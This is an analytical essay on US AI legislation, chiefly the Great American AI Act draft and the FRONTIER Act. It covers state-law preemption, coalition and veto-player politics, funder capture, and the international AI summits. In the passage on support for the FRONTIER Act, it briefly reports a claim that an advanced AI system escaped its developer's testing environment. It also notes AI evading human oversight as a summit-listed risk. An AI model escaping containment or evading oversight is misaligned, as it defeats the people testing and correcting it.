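The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, sets out who would fall into each of the Act's three tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three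 years would also need a safety plan and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. This middle tier could cover a laboratory that spends heavily before it has much to sell, which the draft's revenue test would have missed.

The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. They would have to retain a licensed verifier that continually assesses whether their safety measures are adequate. The bill counts measures as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard leaves a lot to judgement, since a verifier that expected enormous benefits could accept a substantial risk.

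A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, which would limit the executive action that Steve Bannon prefers to legislation.

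| | Discussion draft, 4 June | FRONTIER Act, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier safety, workforce, cybersecurity, research and other matters | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| Outside checks | Audits and assessments every six months for large developers | Yearly audits for large developers, plus continuing assessment of very large ones |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | The Secretary of Commerce can also issue an emergency order |
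| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws overridden | Any specifically about developing AI models | New duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No expiry date in the preemption section |
| Sponsors and early supporters | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | The same six |

Splitting the draft removed a protection relevant to catastrophic risk, along with provisions on other issues. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the whistleblower section the draft's best-thought-out provision and notes that the FRONTIER Act has nothing like it. The bill creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents, but an employee who used it could lose her job. Congress could still pass whistleblower protection, which also exists as a separate bill, but that bill would need its own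 committee time and majority.

The new preemption clause covers fewer subjects but could last longer. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves states free to protect minors and to enforce consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws against those who deploy or use AI. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Because it has no expiry date, states could lose the power to regulate frontier safety for as long as the federal law lasts.

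### The November rewrite

Trahan published an outline of a further version on 19 November 2026, 16 days after the election. That version would turn the clause into floor preemption, so California could keep any part of SB 53 that was stricter than the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico's coverage, it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

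At the start of December, Jay Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, probably because a single national standard was part of the bill's appeal to companies and many Republicans. His office had promoted the July version partly as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". If the federal rule were only a floor, companies would have to follow it everywhere and also meet stricter rules in any state that adopted them.

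No version is close to becoming law. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and said in September that the separate pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her rewrite, according to Broadband Breakfast. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Trahan will then be in the House majority.

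Obernolte's plan to recombine the bills illustrates that a coalition doesn't have to choose permanently between one package and many bills. Sponsors can split a proposal so that each committee handles the parts it knows, then rejoin them when leaders want one vote. This works only if all the parts leave committee, and the safety bill had much further to go than the research bills.

### What unbundling changed

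The FRONTIER Act drew praise from groups that had disliked the draft, and a bill on one subject is simpler to explain. But this history doesn't prove that narrow bills do better, because the sponsors changed both the number of subjects and the treatment of state law between June and July. They could instead have made only one change, by narrowing the preemption clause in the big draft or by filing the safety chapter separately with the old clause. Neither version existed, so nobody can compare the effects of the two changes directly.

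Supporters' stated reasons are the next best evidence. Public Knowledge, a technology-policy consumer group, criticised the draft but later backed the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office attributed this to the narrower preemption clause, which it said answered the group's "central concern". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, still wanted revisions (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). In a release from Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added". Public Knowledge and Parshall were both responding to changes in what the safety bill did, and neither statement credits the removal of the workforce or research titles.

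Releases from a sponsor's office quote people who like the bill, and such groups might not mention procedure even if it mattered to them. Still, the legislators didn't change either, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six members who had supported the draft. The bill later reached 11 co-sponsors, but several things besides its narrower scope could explain the increase.

One of those is how AI systems behaved that summer. According to Lori Trahan's office, Houchin said on the day the bill was introduced that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. In June she had presented the draft chiefly as a national standard that would keep American companies competitive, but in July she argued that such incidents shouldn't be kept private. She might have supported either bill anyway, but an event that makes the danger vivid can win support for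 a safety bill, whether broad or narrow.

Splitting the package helped the other causes advance through Congress more than it helped safety. The research and education bills left committee within weeks, while the FRONTIER Act, which went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, was still waiting for a hearing in mid-September. It is unclear from the record whether the safety chapter would have held up the other bills or benefited from their popularity if the package had stayed together.

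Splitting the bill may also have made a narrow preemption clause easier to defend. Trahan's office explained that the new clause matched the functions the federal law would perform, and Congress has little excuse to cancel state rules on training data in a law confined to catastrophic risk. But a narrow bill doesn't guarantee narrow preemption. The June draft would have overridden California's rule on training-data summaries even though, judging by its section-by-section summary, it also had no federal rule on them.

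The election is a much more likely cause of the November changes than bundling, since the FRONTIER Act was already a separate bill. Trahan will no longer need Republican votes in the House, which makes Obernolte's agreement less valuable to her than it was in July. In the Senate, however, winning four Republican votes might partly depend on the concession he wanted on state laws.

For a safety group, the choice between the two preemption clauses depends largely on what it expects from the states. As an invented example, suppose the federal duties would achieve 40% of the risk reduction the group wants. If states would otherwise achieve 10%, a law that displaced their efforts would bring a net gain of 30 points, and a floor would bring at most 40. If a few large states would otherwise achieve 45%, displacing their efforts would leave the group 5 points worse off than having no federal law.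 Floor preemption avoids that loss, so groups that are optimistic about state legislatures have reason to concede more for it in bargaining.

### Utah, Blackburn and the European Union

Utah's HB 286 was a much smaller package than the Great American AI Act. It combined a safety plan with a child protection plan. Its main duties would have applied to developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earned at least $500 million a year. The child protection plan would have applied only to chatbots with a million monthly users. Both plans would have required companies to disclose how they manage risks, so they fit together more naturally than the titles of the Great American AI Act.

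The Utah bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, its sponsor, withdrew it and plans to bring it back. Protecting children is popular among Republicans, but combining it with frontier safety didn't stop a Republican White House from opposing this bill. The case also doesn't show that the child-protection half would have passed alone, because the administration opposed the whole bill and didn't offer to accept part of it.

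Fiefia's next attempt could meet a different obstacle, federal preemption. If Congress enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Section 9 would block most of the safety half of HB 286 but not the child-protection half. In a state coalition that had combined the two causes, child-protection advocates would still need the state legislature, while AI safety advocates would have much less reason to lobby it. Under Trahan's floor, the safety half could survive to the extent that it was stricter than federal law.

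Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to build a package mainly from causes that conservatives care about. The draft she released in March 2026 combined a federal standard for AI with protections for children online, rights for people whose voice or likeness AI copies, the repeal of Section 230 (the law that shields websites from liability for what users post) and duties concerning catastrophic risk. Each of these has committed supporters, but several also have rich opponents. Repealing Section 230, for example, would draw opposition from online platforms that don't train frontier models and have no reason to fight an audit rule. A provision that attracts allies can therefore also add opponents who would otherwise have ignored the bill. Congress has not passed the proposal.

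The European Union passed a broad law, the AI Act, in 2024. It bans some uses of AI and regulates high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. It also requires disclosure of deepfakes and places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The European Parliament approved the act by 523 votes to 46. The Parliament has no filibuster, and no president can veto its laws, so the vote is weak evidence of whether a similar package could pass in Washington.

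The act's parts didn't take effect together. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. Most rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and gave AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Groups worried about discrimination in hiring thus had to wait another 16 months for the enacted rules they had bargained for, while the rules on the most capable models stayed in force. Groups that support a combined law because of one part have good reason to ask when that part takes effect, and whether legislators can delay it without changing the rest.

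## Why it is easier to unite against a law than for one

Two weeks after Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, more than 130 organisations asked Congress to reject it. They included a service workers' union, a pottery centre in Baltimore, a campaign against sexual exploitation and a group worried about losing control of AI. These organisations would have struggled to write an AI law together, but they didn't need to. They were a blocking coalition, whose members oppose a proposal but need not agree on what should replace it. The members of an affirmative coalition agree on a specific rule they want enacted.

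### Why opposition takes less agreement

Coalition partners can unite against a bill if each of them prefers the status quo to it, and they can reach that view separately and for unrelated reasons. To pass a law, they have to find a text that all of them prefer to the status quo, and if several texts qualify, they have to agree on one.

Suppose a bill would override every state AI law and thereby leave each of five groups worse off by 2 units. All five oppose it. Each also has a policy it would most like to see instead of the bill.

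| Group | Policy it most wants | Group that strongly objects |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety group | Federal licences for advanced models | Digital-rights group |
| Digital-rights group | A ban on online age checks | Child-safety group |
| Child-safety group | No chatbots in schools | Teachers' union |
| Teachers' union | A union veto over new AI at work | Small-government conservatives |
| Small-government conservatives | Closing the federal AI testing office | AI safety group |

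For each policy, the group that wants it gains 3, the group that objects loses 4, and the others are unaffected. If a replacement bill includes licences, the digital-rights group loses 4 and can get back at most 3 from its own policy. The same is true of every other policy and the group that objects to it. All 31 combinations of the five policies therefore leave at least one group worse off than it would be with no law, and a bill containing all five leaves every group worse off by 1. The groups couldn't solve this by compensating each other, because each policy's opponent loses more than its supporter gains.

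If each objection counted for only 2, a bill containing all five policies would leave every group 1 better off. So whether a varied coalition can agree on a law depends on how much its members dislike each other's demands. Campaigning against a bill gives them little reason to find out whether they could agree on one.

A coalition backing a bill in Congress doesn't need unanimity, so it can drop a partner who asks for too much. But it needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, while its opponents need only 41. Opponents may not need a vote if a committee never takes up the bill.

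### Veto players and the status quo

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or institution whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In Washington, the House, the Senate and the president are veto players, though Congress can override the president with enough votes. Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as they disagree more.

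A hypothetical scale for federal AI rules runs from 0 (the status quo, with no federal duties) to 10 (the strictest rules). A House majority wants 8, the senator who would supply the 60th vote wants 3 and the president wants 1. Everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal, so rather than keep the status quo, the House would accept anything up to 10, the senator anything up to 6 and the president anything up to 2. Only a bill below 2 can become law with the president's agreement. If Congress tries to override his veto, the 67th senator becomes decisive. If she wants 2, she would accept anything up to 4.

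Adding a veto player who wants 5 would not change which bills pass, because she would accept every bill the others accept. Adding one who wants 0 would block every bill. A campaign against a law therefore needs only one veto player who prefers the status quo, while a campaign for a law needs every veto player to agree.

Tsebelis found support for his theory in the labour laws western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws on working time and conditions.

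American lobbying also tends to favour the status quo. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues under the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations. They found the issues by asking a random sample of lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. Policy was unchanged on about 70% of the issues after two years and on almost 60% after four. When policy changed, it usually changed a lot. A side's money and other resources were only weakly related to its success, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side.

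These figures don't show that blocking coalitions stopped the other proposals. Many failed because Congress had too little time or interest, and existing policy often reflected the balance of power from earlier fights. Still, Congress's inattention can help defenders of the status quo, while supporters of a new law first have to overcome it.

The advantage depends on the law being discussed. States can already regulate AI, so campaigners against preemption are defending the status quo, but they are trying to change it when they ask for federal audits.

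The drawback of defending the status quo is that the blockers have to keep winning. If a blocking coalition has an 80% chance of defeating each attempt at preemption, its chance of defeating three in a row is 51%. It may also win in Congress and lose ground elsewhere, because a Senate filibuster can't stop executive orders or agency actions. Broadband Breakfast reports that a December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides some of those laws.

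### The campaign against the Great American AI Act

The alliance behind the June campaign formed in the summer of 2025 to defeat a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and that December Congress also left preemption out of the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act was at least the third attempt at preemption in Congress within a year, although it also offered safety rules in exchange for a shorter and narrower limit on state laws.

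In the week of the draft's release, but before the text was public, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began advertising in Massachusetts, urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", according to Roll Call. This suggests that preemption was the main issue from the start. It doesn't prove that ARI ignored what Trahan might offer in return, because the draft was widely expected to include preemption.

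The campaign put much of its pressure on Trahan's own state. MacKenzie writes in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* that ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and other groups gathered thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters. On 16 June, ARI released the letter from more than 200 state lawmakers, led by a Democratic state senator from Massachusetts and a Republican one from Ohio. The signatories warned that companies would use the preemption clause in court against state measures it wasn't meant to cover, including laws on copyrighted training material, child abuse content, discrimination and privacy.

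The letter from the 130 organisations came two days later. Demand Progress, a progressive group that had also campaigned against the earlier attempts, convened them, according to its release *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* gives the full list, which includes the American Federation of Teachers, the Writers Guild of America West and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also signed. ARI and Encode are not on the list and campaigned separately.

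The signatories accepted that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions", including transparency duties for the largest developers and money for training workers. But they objected to its limits on state law, which would let states regulate how AI is deployed but not how it is developed. They thought this distinction would fail in practice, because the only way to stop a model from helping someone build a bioweapon is to train it not to. A company could make the same argument against a state rule that prohibits generating sexual images of children or denying loans because of race.

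Opponents of the clause thought companies could benefit from it without winning in court, because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years fighting a rich company. No court has interpreted the clause, so nobody knows how broadly it would have applied. But the risk of expensive lawsuits is a reasonable objection even if the states would eventually have won most of them.

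The preemption clause gave each partner its own reason to oppose the draft. ARI's fact sheet *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* has separate paragraphs on civil rights, labour, children, artists and frontier risk. The Texas Republican Chip Roy also opposed federal preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

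As an alternative, the signatories proposed that Congress set a strong federal floor and let states build on it. This is real agreement, but it mostly concerns who may regulate AI. Organisations can agree that federal law should be a minimum while disagreeing about whether that minimum should include audits of frontier models, age checks for chatbots or a union's right to bargain over new technology.

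### Leicht's argument about path dependence

The best-known criticism of the campaign comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The Flood*, he argues that the leading safety groups tried to defeat early federal deals because they bet that public concern and stronger state laws would improve any later deal. He says they also committed themselves to the alliance that had fought the 2025 moratorium.

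He thinks each choice was defensible and that the alliance was well suited to delaying legislation. But its members agree on much less about what a law should say. He writes that most of them "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety". Under such a deal, a child-safety group or a union would give up state laws it cares about in exchange for protection against risks that are not its main concern.

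Political scientists call this path dependence, in which an earlier choice makes some later choices harder. Suppose a federal deal would reduce risk by 10 points compared with having no law, but accepting it would end a safety group's alliance. If the allies' help in future fights would reduce risk by 15 points, the group should refuse the deal, even though it would have accepted it had it never joined the alliance. Joining may still have been right, since defeating the 2025 moratorium could have reduced risk by more than those 10 points.

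Leicht also worries that a legislator who cares about safety but disagrees with the alliance on copyright or privacy might see the adverts against Trahan and decide not to propose anything. By his account, the adverts didn't discuss the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

However, Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably "never going to pass anyway". If it had a 2% chance of passing and would have achieved 40% of the risk reduction safety groups wanted, they lost less than 1% of that reduction in expectation when it was defeated. Most of Leicht's case therefore depends on the campaign's effects on later bills.

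### Why the campaigners refused

The campaigners had reasons of their own to reject the draft. ARI objected that it contained no substantive requirements for model safety and would make the existing minimum standards the maximum. It pointed out that California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois regulate development because only developers have the information those laws require them to disclose. Even a group that cared only about catastrophic risk would therefore have lost something to preemption. ARI added that it often celebrates incremental progress and wouldn't oppose a thoughtful federal framework merely for being too modest.

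Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI lent this position some independent support. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. Still, Bullock wanted Congress to fix the bill, whereas the signatories of the June letter wanted it rejected.

Other statements fit Leicht's account better. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. But Roll Call reported that he argued against it partly because states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection, which are his allies' causes more than his own. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, was even less open to a trade. She said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*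 that she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI, but that any attempt to restrict what states can do was "not acceptable".

Both explanations can be true. A safety group may sincerely think a deal is bad and also know that it couldn't accept a slightly better one without losing its partners. An observer could tell the two explanations apart only if someone offered the better deal.

### Whether waiting worked

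The terms improved in July, when the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. In November Trahan proposed making it a floor, as the signatories had asked.

The November revision is weaker evidence that the campaign worked than it first looks, because Democrats had just won the House. The July revision came before the election and only weeks after the letters, but the sponsors had called their text a discussion draft and asked for comments, so they might have narrowed it anyway. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in a statement released by Lori Trahan's office. That suggests outside criticism helped, but it doesn't separate the influence of the groups that negotiated from that of the groups that advertised, since a sponsor has little reason to credit adverts against her own bill.

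A bill with better terms also still has to pass. If waiting raised the share of what safety groups want in the bill from 40% to 60% but cut its chance of passing from 15% to 8%, the expected gain fell from 6% to just under 5%. If the bill had only a 2% chance of passing without the wait, as Leicht's remark might suggest, waiting was clearly worthwhile. These calculations leave out the harm that could occur while there is no federal law, which matters more if the danger is close.

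Safety groups changed position faster than Leicht's argument might suggest. On 3 August, less than seven weeks after the Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter, its senior policy manager called for a federal framework in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had petitioned against the draft, called the FRONTIER Act "very much a step in the right direction" in *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office. Leicht also thought the new bill was worth pursuing. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI welcomed some of the changes but still objected to preemption and the lack of whistleblower protection.

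There is much less evidence that the whole alliance went on to unite in favour of a law. The people who praised the FRONTIER Act in Trahan's release came mostly from AI policy organisations, including two that promote independent checks on AI models. None represented a union or a civil rights group. The release may not list every supporter, but it suggests that the coalition for the bill will be different from the one that opposed the draft. The bill's supporters might also include companies, since Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

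However, this isn't a clear test of Leicht's prediction about the partners, because the July bill no longer required child-safety and civil rights groups to give up their state laws. It would mostly override the safety groups' own state rules, so a safety group can accept some preemption without asking its allies to give up theirs, as long as Congress keeps the clause this narrow. The AFL-CIO would still object to any preemption.

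The adverts did not drive away the six politicians who had already backed the draft, and Trahan moved towards her critics' position. But Leicht also worried about legislators who had not yet spoken, and nobody can count how many of them decided to keep quiet.

A better test may come in 2027, when a safety bill will need votes from at least four Republican senators. If they insist on a single national standard, safety groups will have to choose between those senators and the allies who want a federal floor. Some privacy advocates may be open to compromise. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said in December that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard. State laws would then give way only where they directly conflicted with it. But Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections first, which would also require broad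 agreement.

### Whether a pause is a blocking demand

Like opponents of a bill, a union, a parents' group and a safety group can all call for a pause on AI development without agreeing on what AI companies should do instead. But unlike those opponents, they need Congress to act, because companies may keep training more capable models if it does nothing.

A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs a local permit, so it cannot build if the council refuses or delays. Opponents can therefore get what they want even if some object to the noise and others to the water use or the company. A demand is blocking if its supporters get what they want when the government does nothing. By that test, a mandatory pause is an affirmative demand, because it needs a new law and someone to enforce it.

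Even a power to stop one model requires a lot of drafting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that received an emergency order could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill provides no money for the office that would run the new system and no power to demand documents from companies. An industry-wide pause would need both, plus a rule on which training runs count and a way to detect secret ones.

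Supporters would also have to agree on when the pause should end. A safety group might end it once researchers could show they can control the next generation of models. A union might want protection for workers first, and someone worried about China might end it as soon as a Chinese company refused to stop. The partner with the most demanding condition would decide how long the pause lasts if every condition has to be met, and the partner with the easiest would decide if any one is enough.

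A call for a pause can unite people at a protest much as opposition to a bill can, but only until someone has to write the law. PauseAI US avoids part of the problem because its members have all accepted its proposed solution, which makes them an affirmative coalition with a short list of demands. But once those demands are in a bill, AI companies, chip makers and China hawks can unite against it without agreeing on anything else.

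Congress could reverse this advantage by requiring a licence before a company trains a model above a certain size. The company could not start training while the government refused or delayed the licence, and people with different complaints could oppose the same application. But passing the licensing law would first require a coalition in favour of it.

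## How partners can dilute or take over an agenda

A safety group that wants a new rule, such as a licensing law, will need partners, who will have plans of their own. Suppose a group with ten staff wants outside audits of AI developers and forms a coalition with a union and a child-safety group. The partners could weaken the push for audits in three ways.

- **Dilution of effort.** Four of the ten staff start working on layoffs and chatbots. Audits are still the group's first demand on paper, but it holds fewer meetings about them. The loss would show up in budgets, timesheets and the subjects the group raises with legislators.
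- **Bargaining away.** The staff keep working on audits, but the coalition drops the clause to win a senator's vote. Anyone could see this by comparing drafts of the bill, and the group would ask for audits again the next year.
- **Agenda capture.** After a few years the group stops asking for audits, because a partner or funder has replaced that aim with another. The change would appear in its stated aims, perhaps soon after a change in its income or its board.

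An unrestricted gift would help show whether partners had diluted a group's agenda or taken it over. A group that was only spread thin would hire more people for its original work, such as audits, while a captured group would spend the money on its new cause. But a captured group can look much like one that changed its mind for good reasons, so private letters and the order of events are better evidence than published aims.

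Legislators removed the audit requirement from California's SB 53 before the final vote. This looks like bargaining, because Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, later welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits.

### Why small constituencies lose their clauses

Suppose a bill has 57 supporters in the Senate and needs 60. Its sponsors can drop one of four clauses, and dropping any of them would lose some senators and gain others.

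| Clause dropped | Senators lost | Senators gained | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and children | 9 | 2 | 50 |
| Retraining for workers | 6 | 1 | 52 |
| Electricity prices | 8 | 2 | 51 |
| Outside audits | 1 | 4 | 60 |

The sponsors will drop the audits, even if they privately think audits matter most. How many senators they lose by dropping a clause depends on how many organised people care about it, and how many they gain depends on who opposes it. If no senator had objected to audits, dropping them would have gained no votes, and the sponsors would have kept them. A demand with few organised supporters is therefore at risk mainly when somebody powerful opposes it.

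Rules on catastrophic risk would usually protect nearly everyone a little, so few people join an organisation to demand them. The companies that would have to obey them are usually rich and well organised.

Safety groups may also find it hard to make a convincing threat to leave. Suppose a bill is worth 10 to a safety group if it includes audits and 4 if it doesn't. The group still prefers the weaker bill to no bill, and its partners know this. A union that gets nothing from the bill unless its own clause is included can threaten to leave more convincingly. A safety group would have more leverage if it controlled something its partners couldn't easily replace, such as money, technical drafting or the support of the 60th senator.

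### Whose issues broad organisations neglect

Some of the best evidence on dilution comes from organisations that represent people with different needs. *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power* summarises Strolovitch's research for her 2007 book *Affirmative Advocacy*. She surveyed 286 American organisations that campaigned for groups such as women, people of colour and people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at 40 of them.

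Each organisation in the survey rated, from 1 to 5, how active it had been on several issues. Women's organisations, for example, rated their work on violence against women, which could affect any woman. They also rated their work on affirmative action in higher education, which mainly affected college-educated women, and on welfare reform, which mainly affected poorer women. A large majority of organisations were significantly less active on the issues of their worse-off members than on those of their better-off members, even when the neglected issue affected more people.

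The most extreme result concerned public funding for reproductive health services. Only eight of 66 economic justice organisations did anything about it, and their average activity was 1.16, barely above the minimum. Officers often assumed that another organisation would deal with such an issue. One director said that when his organisation acted on reproductive health funding, it just signed on to "other people's stuff".

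Organisations were somewhat more likely to use coalitions for these neglected issues, but they put less money and energy into them than into their other coalition work. Strolovitch adds that coalitions can push members to moderate their positions by giving up the worse-off members' issues, so negotiators may also trade away the demands that get little effort.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because catastrophic risk threatens everyone, not just a disadvantaged minority within a larger group. But partners in an AI coalition may also treat the issue as somebody else's job. For example, a union might sign a letter about losing control of AI and leave the lobbying to safety groups.

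The survey shows which issues organisations neglected, but not whether joining a coalition caused the neglect. If the union in this example would otherwise have done nothing about catastrophic risk, it hasn't diluted anything. Dilution does more harm when a safety group's own staff move to other subjects, and the survey provides little evidence of how often that happens.

### The NAACP and its largest funder

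In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Francis calls it "movement capture" when funders use their money to shape the decisions of civil rights organisations. Her example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which worked mainly against lynching and mob violence in the 1910s and 1920s. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House, but the bill died in the Senate. In 1923 it won a Supreme Court case establishing that a trial dominated by a mob is not a fair trial.

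The American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, gave small grants to the anti-lynching campaign in 1922 and 1923. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only Black member of the Fund's board, sent the board five recommendations, listing aid for the anti-lynching campaign first and fairer funding for Black schools last.

In May 1929 the board stopped accepting applications and began designing its own projects. A committee proposed spending about $300,000 on civil rights that year, including $10,000 for work against lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The plan the board approved in 1930, by six votes to five, dropped lynching and offered the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits about schools, railway cars, juries and housing.

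Letters between the two organisations suggest that the NAACP was reluctant. Walter White, one of its leaders, sent the Fund a draft "along the lines which you suggested" and added that he had "no pride of authorship". Francis also read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence was the board's main concern every year until 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply.

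Her own account limits the claim in two ways. The NAACP kept lobbying Congress against lynching, though on a much smaller scale than before. And the Fund did not limit the campaign to education in 1930. The Depression destroyed much of the Fund's wealth, and the NAACP's lawyer Charles Hamilton Houston then decided that $10,000 was too little for a national campaign on more than one issue.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes that this was capture. Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, reports Witt's view that the NAACP's leaders subtly turned the Fund's money towards an agenda they already had. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, argues that the lawsuits were partly meant to give Black workers legal protection from violence so that they could organise. More recently, he has said that both sides changed through the relationship.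 Johnson sat on the committee that wrote the plan, which supports Witt, but White's letters suggest that he was not getting what he wanted.

The campaign that followed led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. The term "capture" therefore describes who chose an organisation's aim, and a captured organisation may still achieve something important.

The NAACP was also unusually dependent on one source of money. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation or individual had given it $1,000 or more, and Francis expects funders to have most influence when an organisation is new or short of money. AI safety has several wealthy donors, so in some coalitions the safety groups will be the ones offering money. A safety donor that funds a parents' group, for example, could dilute or take over the parents' agenda.

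The closer parallel is a safety group that relies on an AI company for money, as the Public First network partly relies on Anthropic. Although a large gift isn't evidence of capture, it would be evidence if the network dropped a demand soon after Anthropic objected to it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits are a useful case because governments signed a text at each one. The summits' subject and the list of signatories both broadened over time.

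| Summit | Signatories | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks include help with chemical or biological weapons and AI evading human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61, without the United States or Britain | Praise for the safety work of the first two summits, but an emphasis on open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
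| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88, including the United States, Britain and China | An opening about sharing AI's benefits, with "secure and trusted" AI as one of seven pillars |

(The last two totals include international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 signatories for New Delhi.)

The shift from frontier risks to economic growth and social inclusion probably came at the Paris summit, where Kraus (2025) places it in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with having "widened the lens" a year later, but the summit texts fit the earlier date better.

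The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also moved away from its earlier emphasis while its membership stayed the same, which suggests that the wider membership didn't cause the change. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct for AI developers that included testing whether models could replicate themselves. Its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, as Kraus points out, doesn't contain the word "safety".

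The change of government in the US explains part of this. The Trump administration opposed international limits on AI, and Vice President JD Vance used the Paris summit to criticise "hand-wringing about safety". But France had changed course before Trump's election. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although it had proposed regulating such models 18 months earlier. Between those two dates, the French AI company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, had warned that the Act could kill the company.

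Economic competition therefore seems to explain France's position better, and the change of president seems to better explain the American refusal to sign in Paris. Investment also became a larger part of the summits. The Paris summit ended with commitments worth more than 100 billion, and at the New Delhi summit India's technology minister claimed over $250 billion for infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*.

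Hosts also had a lot of influence. The New Delhi declaration's opening sentence, about sharing AI's benefits, was already in a revised draft sent to delegations nine days before the adoption (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). That suggests the emphasis was in place before leaders arrived, though governments may have bargained over earlier drafts. The summit was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), where a host could reasonably care more about access to AI than about the most advanced models.

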